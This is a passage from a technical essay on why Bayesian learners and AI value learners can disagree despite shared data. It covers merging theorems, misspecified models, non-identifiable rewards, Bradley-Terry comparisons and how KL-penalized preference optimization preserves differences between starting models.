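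Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to work out when this can happen. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. They assume the two people agree on the diagram and on every conditional probability in it, and differ only in their priors for the nodes that no arrow enters. If every path from those nodes to the data passes through the hypothesis, the two people must update in the same direction. But they may update in opposite directions if a background factor can reach the data by another path, as the players' colours do in the chess example.

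One of their networks shows how the death penalty results could have come from sound reasoning. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. Bob's numbers are the reverse, so each of them expects to disagree with the experts. Both assume that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, and that if the experts are wrong, researchers' bias makes the result equally likely to go either way.

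Two conflicting studies then suggest that the experts are wrong, because studies conflict 50% of the time in that case and only 18% of the time otherwise. Alice thinks the experts deny deterrence, so her probability of deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%. The network also reproduces most of the changes the students reported after reading only one of the studies.

Jern and colleagues claim only that their results can't rule out that the students reasoned this way. The effect also doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. When the researchers set the probabilities at random, the networks that allow divergence produced it in roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

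### An invented example: users who leave

The following illustration applies the same idea to value learning. Two learners, L and M, study a chatbot's logs to find out whether its users want blunt answers. Their only evidence is whether a user leaves right after getting one. People might leave because they have what they came for, or because the answer annoyed them. The learners agree on how often users would leave in each case:

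| | Users want blunt answers | Users don't want them |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is a sign of satisfaction | 80% leave | 20% leave |
| Leaving is a sign of annoyance | 20% leave | 80% leave |

Both learners start with a probability of 0.5 that users want blunt answers. But L is 90% sure that leaving signals satisfaction, while M is 90% sure that it signals annoyance. When the first user leaves, L's probability rises to 0.74 and M's falls to 0.26.

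More data makes the disagreement worse. Suppose that 80% of users leave in the long run. Both learners can then rule out two of the table's four cells, but the logs fit the top left and bottom right cells equally well. L ends with a probability of 0.9 that users want blunt answers and M ends with 0.1, and more logs won't change either number.

L and M also make exactly the same forecast for every user. The betting sceptic in Vovk's theorem could therefore never profit from the difference between them, and a developer could not use their prediction records to choose one over the other. To make L and M converge, the developer would need another kind of evidence that both interpret in the same way, such as users' survey answers about why they left.

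Training on pairwise comparisons prevents the simplest form of this problem, because the developer fixes what a choice means. In the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the higher score is always more likely to be chosen. So when a rater chooses answer $a$, the likelihood ratio for "$a$ has the higher score" is above 1 for every learner that assumes the model, whatever its prior. That choice cannot polarize two such learners on which answer is better, but it can still polarize them on why it is better. If the chosen answer was both blunt and short, one learner may take the choice as evidence that raters care about bluntness, and another as evidence that they care about brevity.

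### Consensus or polarization in the long run

By the merging theorem, learners who polarize at first will come together once they have seen all the evidence, provided their priors meet the condition of absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart prove what happens when that condition holds only in part, and they call their result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

Let two learners have priors $P$ and $Q$. Every $Q$ is a mixture

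$$Q = \delta\, Q_a + (1-\delta)\, Q_s,$$

where $Q_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and $Q_s$ is certain of some event to which $P$ gives probability zero. The weight $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. The law assumes that the evidence keeps growing and eventually settles every event the learners have opinions about. It also assumes that the learners can share the evidence, meaning that $P$ gives positive probability to any finite record that has positive probability under $Q$. Then, according to $Q$, the total variation distance $d_n$ goes to zero with probability $\delta$ and to one with probability $1-\delta$.

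$Q$ can be seen as the prior of a learner who tosses a biased coin to choose between $Q_a$ and $Q_s$. The merging theorem applies under $Q_a$, but under $Q_s$ one learner is certain of something that the other rules out, and updating never changes a probability of zero or one.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is the special case in which $\delta = 1$. The law also implies that, when $\delta < 1$, a learner cannot coherently give any positive probability to the distance settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6, or to its swinging back and forth forever. In the voting example, $\delta = 0.5$, because the broad learner assigned a 50% chance to merging with the narrow one.

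Like Miller and Sanchirico, Nielsen and Stewart object to taking absolute continuity for granted. But learners at maximal distance can still make similar forecasts. With a true share of 0.6, for example, the broad and narrow learners reach maximal distance, yet their forecasts for the next rater end up only 0.1 apart.

The requirement that the evidence eventually settle everything matters more for value learners. In the example of the departing users, the distance between L and M stays at 0.8 however many users they observe. The law allows this because the logs never settle what leaving means. Choices, ratings and logs are indirect evidence of what people want, so a value learner's evidence will usually be incomplete in the same way.

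### Learners who are unsure what signals mean

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) analyses this kind of incompleteness in general. In the simplest case, the world is in state $A$ or state $B$, and two learners watch an endless series of signals, each either $a$ or $b$. The standard model assumes that the learners know how often $a$ occurs in each state, so they can tell which state they are in once they have seen enough signals.

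Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption. Their learners have a probability density $f_A$ over the possible long-run shares of $a$ in state $A$, and another density $f_B$ for state $B$. Both densities are positive for every share from 0 to 1, so every share is possible in either state.

As the signals accumulate, both learners find out the long-run share $\rho$. Chance variation no longer matters at that point, and additional signals only confirm $\rho$. All that remains is to ask how strongly this share favours one state over the other, which depends on the densities the learner started with. If $\pi$ is the learner's prior probability for $A$, its belief in $A$ approaches

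$$\frac{\pi f_A(\rho)}{\pi f_A(\rho) + (1-\pi) f_B(\rho)}.$$

Suppose that for both learners the observed share has a density of 4 in state $A$ and 1 in state $B$. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.2 for $A$ ends at $0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5$. One that starts at 0.8 ends at $3.2/(3.2 + 0.2)$, or about 0.94. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.44 and will not shrink further.

The two learners' disagreement about the state is compatible with the merging theorem. They come to agree about all future signals, and their priors satisfy absolute continuity. But the state is not a signal, so agreement about the signals doesn't force agreement about the state.

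The gap can also widen if the learners have different densities, as in L and M's disagreement about the departing users. Only two long-run shares were possible there, so probabilities take the place of densities. For the observed share of 80%, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for L, and 0.1 and 0.9 for M. An earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), shows that this widening can be inevitable. If the two learners' ratios $f_B/f_A$ differ by at least some fixed amount at every share, there are priors from which their disagreement will grow whatever signals arrive. The learners can work this out, so they agree in advance that they will end up further apart.

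When a learner is unsure how reliable its signals are, too much evidence pointing the same way can also make it trust them less, which seems sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it help a candidate for promotion, and five would help more, but 2,000 would make the president doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a value learner that saw only perfect ratings for an answer would have reason to suspect the ratings.

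### How little doubt is enough?

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even learners who are almost sure what the signals mean can end up disagreeing substantially. For every standard model, they can add doubts about the signals' meaning that shrink to nothing while both learners remain nearly certain that they will end up a substantial distance apart.

In a numerical example of the basic construction, L expects 70% of signals to be $a$ in state $A$ and 70% to be $b$ in state $B$, give or take a quarter of a percentage point. M expects 71% in both cases, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the signals are useless, in which case every share of $a$ signals is equally likely in either state. L starts with a probability of 1/3 for state $A$, and M starts with 2/3.

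Now suppose the long-run share of $a$ is exactly 70%. L expects this share in state $A$, so its probability for $A$ climbs to about 99.99%. But the share is outside M's margin, so M treats the signals as useless and goes back to its prior of 2/3. If the share had been 71%, M would have learned the state and L would have gone back to its prior of 1/3. Before any signals arrive, each learner is about 99% sure that it will learn the truth and that the other won't.

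The theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect, and these learners are odd because a difference of one percentage point changes their reactions so much. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also study a more natural kind of doubt, in which the probability of a share declines smoothly with its distance from the expected one. The result then depends on how fast the probability declines in the tails of the distribution, far from the centre. As the doubt shrinks to zero, disagreement also vanishes if the tails are thin, like those of the normal distribution, but some remains if they are thick, like those of the Pareto distribution.

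Suppose L expects a 60% share of $a$ in state $A$ and 40% in state $B$, while M expects 90% and 10%. Both start with a probability of 0.5 for $A$. The share turns out to be 60%, so L becomes nearly certain of $A$. This share is 30 points from what M expects in state $A$ and 50 points from what it expects in state $B$. With thin tails and very little doubt, that difference is overwhelming evidence, and M becomes nearly certain of $A$ too. With thick tails, the evidence can be quite weak. If the density falls with the square of the distance, the likelihood ratio is only $(50/30)^2$, or about 2.8, and M's probability of $A$ stops at 74%.

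The size of the effect depends on how much the learners' expectations differ. If they had expected 70% and 80%, and the share turned out to be 70%, M would have reached 96%. The fragility result is therefore less alarming for learners that interpret signals in similar ways, at least when their doubts have this smooth form.

Thick tails arise when a learner is uncertain about its own model. For instance, a normal distribution with unknown variance leads to the thick-tailed t-distribution. Thin tails would be hard to justify for a value learner, because nobody knows precisely how often people's clicks reflect what they want.

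Disagreement can also shrink for a long time before it grows. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the standard model leads to agreement and the doubt is small enough, the learners' beliefs will come arbitrarily close and stay close for an arbitrarily long time, even if they diverge later. Early signals give only a rough idea of the share, which both learners interpret in much the same way. Their interpretations differ only once they know the share precisely.

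In one calculation, the learners start at 2/3 and 1/3 and have doubts of about one part in a thousand. Their expected disagreement falls at first, starts to grow rapidly after about 30 signals, and eventually approaches 5/9, well above the initial disagreement of 1/3. So a developer who sees two value learners move closer as data arrive can't conclude that they will stay close.

### Learners with different wrong models

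So far, the truth has been among the possibilities each learner considered. In practice, a value learner's model of how people make choices is bound to be wrong in some respects. In general, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model concentrates its beliefs on whichever of the available possibilities fit the data best, which is why the narrow learner settled at 0.5. The usual measure of fit is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how badly a model predicts data from the true source. Two learners with different wrong models can have different best fits, and then more data will separate them.

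Two learners can even become certain of opposite conclusions while agreeing on which state each signal supports. In a version of an example from Acemoglu and colleagues' appendix, both learners are sure that at least 75% of signals are $a$ in state $A$. One is sure that at most 25% are $a$ in state $B$, and the other is sure that at most 0.1% are. The actual share is 30%, which neither learner considers possible in either state. The first learner becomes certain of state $B$ because 30% is much closer to 25% than to 75%. The second becomes certain of state $A$ because, given its beliefs, a 30% share would be extremely unlikely in $A$ but even less likely in $B$.

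Both attribute the mismatch to chance, however large the sample grows. If they had given other shares even a small probability, they would eventually have revised their beliefs about how the signals work. Unjustified certainty about a model can leave two learners in total disagreement, though doubt about it can also keep them from agreeing completely, as the fragility result shows.

A wrong model causes further trouble if the learner's actions affect what it observes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that, for a single decision-maker, which possibilities fit best depends on how often the decision-maker has taken each action. Two learners with the same wrong model could end up with different beliefs because they acted differently. A single learner might not settle on a belief, since new beliefs lead to new actions,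 which change the data and may change the beliefs again. Bohren and Hauser (2018) examine wrong models among people who learn from one another.

A wrong model can drive learners far apart even without such feedback, as in the example of the departing users. Suppose L is now completely sure that leaving is a sign of satisfaction, and M that it is a sign of annoyance. In reality, people leave for many reasons, and 55% leave whether or not they want blunt answers, so the logs contain no information about what users want. But L expects 80% to leave if users want blunt answers and 20% if they don't, and 55% is closer to 80%. After 100 users, 55 of whom have left, the likelihood ratio is $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of blunt answers for L and against them for M.

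A developer could catch this error by checking either learner's forecasts against the logs, since both predict that 80% of users will leave. The same check would reveal no error in the original example, where both learners forecast correctly and disagree only about what people want.

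## Can learners predict the same choices and still hold different values?

Two learners can make identical, accurate predictions of people's choices and still disagree about what those people want, as L and M did in the example of the departing users. The problem is general because choices also depend on how far ahead people look and what mistakes they make, and different combinations of wants, foresight and mistakes can produce exactly the same choices. Values are often not identifiable from choices, meaning that even unlimited data on choices would not single out one answer. Some of this ambiguity makes no difference to what an AI should do.

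### Why the prior survives

Let $v$ be a complete hypothesis about a person, covering both what they want and how their wants lead to choices. Suppose the probability of the data $x$ depends on $v$ only through some summary $s = T(v)$, such as the share of users who leave. All hypotheses with the same summary then give the data the same probability, so $P(x \mid v) = P(x \mid s)$, and Bayes's rule gives

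$$P(v \mid s, x) = \frac{P(x \mid v)\,P(v \mid s)}{P(x \mid s)} = P(v \mid s).$$

The data can change a learner's beliefs about the summary $s$, but not its beliefs about the values $v$ given that summary. Even with unlimited data, the learner's final belief about values is $P(v \mid s)$, which comes entirely from its prior.

That is why L and M would still disagree about the departing users even with more logs. For the same reason, Acemoglu and colleagues' learners could agree about every signal but not about the state.

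In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for an AI that watches a person repeatedly choose among several options. The person learns from the outcomes but misperceives some of them at a fixed rate. Suppose they recognise every success but mistake half of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time then seem to them to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased person whose options actually succeed 60% and 80% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so however long the AI watches, the relative odds it gives these two explanations never change.

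This matters if the AI could offer a third option that succeeds 70% of the time, because that option would be best for the biased person but not for the unbiased one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given task if reward functions that would produce the same data always lead to the same result in that task.

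### A constant for each prompt

Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that comparisons determine each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores only up to an added constant. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the constant is harmless for a chatbot choosing among answers to a question it has already received. It is also harmless in preference optimization, because the language model can't choose its prompts and the constant shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt equally.

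The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose L scores two answers about leaving a job at 2 and 1, and two answers about a friend's marriage at 4 and 3. M gives the marriage answers the same scores but scores the job answers at 7 and 6. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers as training data would keep both marriage answers if they used L and both job answers if they used M. The constant also matters for a system that declines to answer when no answer scores above some threshold.

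Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this effect in *Poolwise*, using six open reward models and 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When they kept the top-scoring 30% of all the answers, the average rating was 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other answers to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

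So the constants contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. The two largest losses came from models trained only on pairwise comparisons, an objective that does not constrain the constants. Presumably these networks still produced sensible constants because they use the same weights for every prompt. That is reassuring about these six models, but the information came from how the networks generalise rather than from the comparisons, so another network could produce different constants.

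### The journey or the destination

A series of decisions adds another ambiguity, because a person may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Reinforcement learning describes such problems with states, actions that move a person between them, and a reward for each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

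Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to the rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, now called potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole course of action, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The total reward of every course of action from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the ranking without further assumptions about the environment.

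Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe what can happen when a reward bonus isn't potential-based. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based bonus would have offset the reward for riding towards the goal with an equal penalty for riding away.

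This freedom to change the rewards helps someone designing them but is a problem for someone trying to infer them. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much of the reward remains undetermined. They assume that people choose better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to infer. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour provides only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 numbers, one for each state, that can take any value.

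Suppose someone at home can stay in or take a train to the coast, and from the coast can only come home. L infers that the person gets a reward of 1 from the ride and 0 from being at the coast. M infers a reward of 0 from the ride and 1.25 from being at the coast. The coast reward comes one step after the ride, so with a discount factor of 0.8 it is worth 1 at the time of the ride, and both learners predict the same behaviour. Applying potential shaping to L's rewards, with a potential of 0 at home and −1.25 at the coast, gives M's rewards.

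If engineering works force the train to turn back halfway, an AI acting on L's rewards still buys the ticket, while one acting on M's has no reason to. Ng and colleagues' guarantee also holds when the environment changes, but only if the shaping term depends on where the train actually ends up. If the term were recalculated for a ride that turns back, the reward would be 1, as it is under L. But M has stored a reward of 0 for boarding, wherever the train goes.

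Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. A learner can fit all the behaviour it saw in one environment and still assign any expected reward to actions that have different consequences in another. The ambiguity is therefore mostly harmless until the AI moves to a new environment, where it can be disastrous. It also undermines the hope that an AI could do better than the people it learns from, because the AI would need to know their rewards to do that, though not to imitate them. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early result that a learner can match an expert's behaviour without finding the expert's weights.

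### Wants and mistakes

So far, the learner has known how people turn wants into choices. If it has to infer that too, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Add a number $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry model to represent how reliably raters choose the answer they value more:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))\big).$$

When 73% of raters choose the blunt answer, the data show only that $\beta$ times the gap in value is 1. The gap could be 1 with $\beta = 1$, or 2 with less reliable raters and $\beta = 0.5$. Both gaps rank the answers the same way, but the size of the gap matters when a system weighs the gain against something else, such as the penalty for drifting from the base model. $\beta$ and the gap could also both be −1, which would mean that raters value the other answer more but systematically choose against their own wishes. An AI that learned this explanation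 would give people the answers they tend to reject.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises the point. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing the same policy. Unlike the ambiguity about the train, this ambiguity may remain however many environments the learner observes.

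Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner $p$ and reward function $R$. By this measure, the hypothesis that a person wants the opposite of everything they pursue is hardly more complex than the sensible one, so simplicity does little to rule it out, however strange it seems. Two minus signs are enough to turn $(p, R)$ into a planner that minimises reward and a reward function with its sign reversed, and the resulting behaviour is identical.

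Other bad explanations are probably simpler than the truth. A person might want nothing and just happen to follow their policy, or might want to do exactly what they do at each moment, for its own sake. Either explanation requires little more than the policy itself, while the true explanation must also specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the true explanation is therefore more complex, and they state this as a conjecture. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

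Two learners can also differ permanently because program length depends on the programming language. Suppose each learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit of program. If the reversed hypothesis takes three more bits than the sensible one in L's language and three fewer in M's, L gives odds of eight to one for the sensible hypothesis and M gives eight to one against it. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can change these odds.

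The argument also applies to asking people what they want, because their answers are behaviour too, and a learner could assume a planner that makes those answers mistakes. Brain scans would be a different kind of evidence, which the theorem doesn't cover. But a commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that someone would still have to decide how to interpret the scans.

### Different comparisons from the same people

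Learners can also end up with different rewards because they share a wrong model and see different comparisons. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

L's developer collects only comparisons of A with B and of B with C. The Bradley-Terry model fits these perfectly with a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, for each pair. L ranks A highest and predicts that 84% of raters would prefer A to C, but only 30% do. M's developer collects only comparisons of B with C and of C with A. M ranks B highest and A lowest, and predicts that 84% would prefer B to A, but again only 30% do. The two learners have the same model and the same raters, but more data of the same kind would only make L more certain that A is best and M more certain that B is.

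Comparing all three pairs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scores still depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest available fit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by these frequencies. If the three pairs appear equally often, all the answers get the same score. But if 45% of comparisons are A with B, 45% are B with C and only 10% are C with A, then A gets the highest score by a clear margin, and the model predicts that 71% prefer A to C.

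Two learners that see the same mixture of pairs converge, but not on the truth. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, models trained on preferences that violated the Bradley-Terry assumption approached the same scores as models trained on preferences that satisfied it. After 131,072 comparisons, however, predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the assumption was violated, compared with 2.8 when it held.

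It is unclear how common such cycles are. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a long debate about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and notes that a group can have them even if none of its members do. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The 70% majorities in the example above require at least a tenth of raters to be inconsistent themselves, because a rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities.

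Munos and colleagues propose training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent the cycle, and with enough data, what it learns about a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears. Its predictions still don't determine which answer is best. The researchers therefore look for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average, which here means giving each of the three answers a third of the time.

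### What makes values identifiable

Where different values produce the same data, a learner's conclusions still depend on its prior, so the remedy is to collect data on which those values differ. For the traveller, it would be enough to see whether they still board on days when the train turns back. If they do, they like the ride. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments can determine all the rewards up to a single constant, as long as actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Observing behaviour under two discount factors can do the same. For someone with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.4, a trip would still be worth 1 according to L but only 0.5 according to M, so M would predict fewer trips.

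These results hold only if the rewards are the same in both cases and the randomness in people's choices is known. In practice, the environments must also differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the inferred rewards.

If the randomness in people's choices is known, their mistakes reveal how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, a 73% majority indicates a gap in reward of 1, and a 95% majority a gap of about 3. Raters who never made mistakes would choose the better answer every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only which answer is better. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, however short, would determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparisons between complete courses of action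 still cannot rule out potential shaping.

Richer feedback can determine some of what comparisons leave undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models to match both the average rating of each prompt's answers and the differences between those answers' ratings. The larger of these models selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by models trained on the differences alone, even though the latter ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better.

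When raters differ, rankings of three or more answers can provide information that pairwise choices don't. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types of rater in a population. For example, if half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because everyone puts B in the middle in the first and A in the middle in the second.

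A learner can also look for gaps in what it has been taught. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses statistical patterns in a person's teaching to detect which features of a task are still ambiguous, then asks about them.

Biechy and colleagues consider a more intrusive test in which the AI deliberately makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can fail to distinguish unbiased users from people who misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate regardless of what they believe. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly reacts to the failures as an unbiased person would.

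Researchers can also make learners agree by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how a normalisation picks one reward function from all those that fit the behaviour. One simple normalisation sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. The traveller at the coast has only one possible action, so its probability is 1 and the coast gets a reward of zero, even if the traveller loves the sea. Two learners that follow this convention will converge without learning anything more about the traveller.

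### Do shared assumptions about people close the gap?

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, even though the same impossibility results apply to them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. If developers could build these assumptions into value learners, the remaining ambiguity might be small.

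Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the most alarming possibilities, such as a learner concluding that people want the opposite of what they choose. Neither of two learners can conclude this if both assume that raters are more likely than not to choose the answer they value more, because $\beta$ must then be positive. More detailed assumptions can also help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier findings that explicitly modeling people's systematic errors can improve reward inference.

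But small differences in the assumptions can change close decisions. Suppose both learners believe that raters try to choose the better answer, but M also believes that raters overrate long answers by 0.5 points. If 73% of raters choose the longer of two answers, L infers a gap of 1 point and M a gap of 0.5, so they agree on which is better. If only 60% choose it, L infers a gap of 0.4 in favour of the longer answer, while M concludes that the shorter one is slightly better. They will disagree about every longer answer that wins between 50% and 62% of the vote, however many votes they see.

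People's own assumptions differ by more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their values. The shared assumptions therefore seem to rule out absurd interpretations but not to settle contested ones, where a value learner most needs help.

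Learners can also agree on a false assumption. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's writer describes a learner that assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The writer thinks this assumption is better than most but could fail if, for example, people say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. Two learners that shared the assumption would then make the same error.

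Language models may pick up many assumptions about people from human writing, without any developer stating them. If models trained on similar text agree about what people want, part of that agreement will come from these shared assumptions, and more choice data may not be able to show whether the assumptions are right.

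## What does training do to differences present at the start?

Two language models trained by preference optimization on the same reward can keep part of their initial difference. More data doesn't remove it, because the usual training objective penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Gradient descent can also preserve differences when the objective has no such penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

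In preference optimization, a policy $\pi$ gives a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt. The developer chooses a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the previous section, which stood for raters' reliability.

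*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so extra probability must be worth the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

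$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. PPO tries to approximate this policy, and DPO has the same optimum.

### A Bayesian update that happens only once

The formula looks like Bayes's rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue for reading it that way. If we subtract a constant so that every reward is negative and set $\beta$ to 1, we can treat $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that answer $y$ is acceptable. With the reference policy as the prior, $\pi^*(y)$ is then the posterior probability of $y$ given that it is acceptable. They show that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the model and this posterior.

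This reading explains why the penalty exists. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model maximising reward alone would always give an answer that 51% of raters preferred and never the one that 49% preferred.

Enough data overwhelmed the prior when two learners estimated a share of votes, but it won't here. In the voting example, each new vote updated the learners' beliefs again. Here, more comparisons make the estimate of $r$ more accurate, but $r$ enters the formula only once, with a weight of $1/\beta$ that doesn't grow with the data. The prior also describes how often to give each answer rather than what people want. A developer could therefore know people's preferences perfectly and still end up with a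 policy that depends on the reference.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing KL with other measures from the same broad family doesn't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly splits a trained model's error into a part that more data can shrink under suitable conditions and a part that comes from the objective and can remain.

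### What the penalty preserves

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference gives an answer probability zero, the answer stays at zero however high its reward. This parallels absolute continuity in the merging theorem. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability can have much the same effect. Suppose an answer starts a billion times less likely than its rival. With $\beta = 0.5$, it needs a reward advantage of $0.5 \ln 10^9$, or about 10.4, to become equally likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, that means more than 99.99% of raters prefer it. PPO also learns only from answers the model produces, and the model may never produce this one.

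For answers that both have some probability, divide the formula for A by the formula for B and take logarithms. The constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Training adds the same amount to the log-odds of every model that uses this reward and this $\beta$. The gap in log-odds between two starting models therefore does not change during training.

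In the earlier example of the person who asks about leaving a secure job, L starts out giving the blunt answer, A, with probability 0.8, and M gives it with probability 0.3. Otherwise they give answer B, which leaves the decision open. If 73% of raters prefer A, its reward advantage is 1, so with $\beta = 0.5$ training raises both models' log-odds of giving A by 2. L's odds rise from 4 to about 29.6 and M's from 0.43 to about 3.2, which gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.76. L's odds are still 9.3 times M's, as they were at the start.

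Whether L and M have converged depends on the measure. The gap between their probabilities of giving the blunt answer fell from 0.50 to 0.21, and a lower $\beta$ would shrink it further. At $\beta = 0.1$, both models would give that answer at least 99.98% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, L would give it 87% of the time and M only 41%, so they would usually answer differently.

The gap in probabilities can also grow. Suppose L had started at 0.99 and M at 0.5, and raters had preferred B by the same margin. With $\beta = 0.5$, L would fall only to 0.93 while M would fall to 0.12, so the gap would grow from 0.49 to 0.81. Both models would move toward B, but L's initial preference would be too strong for the reward to change its usual answer.

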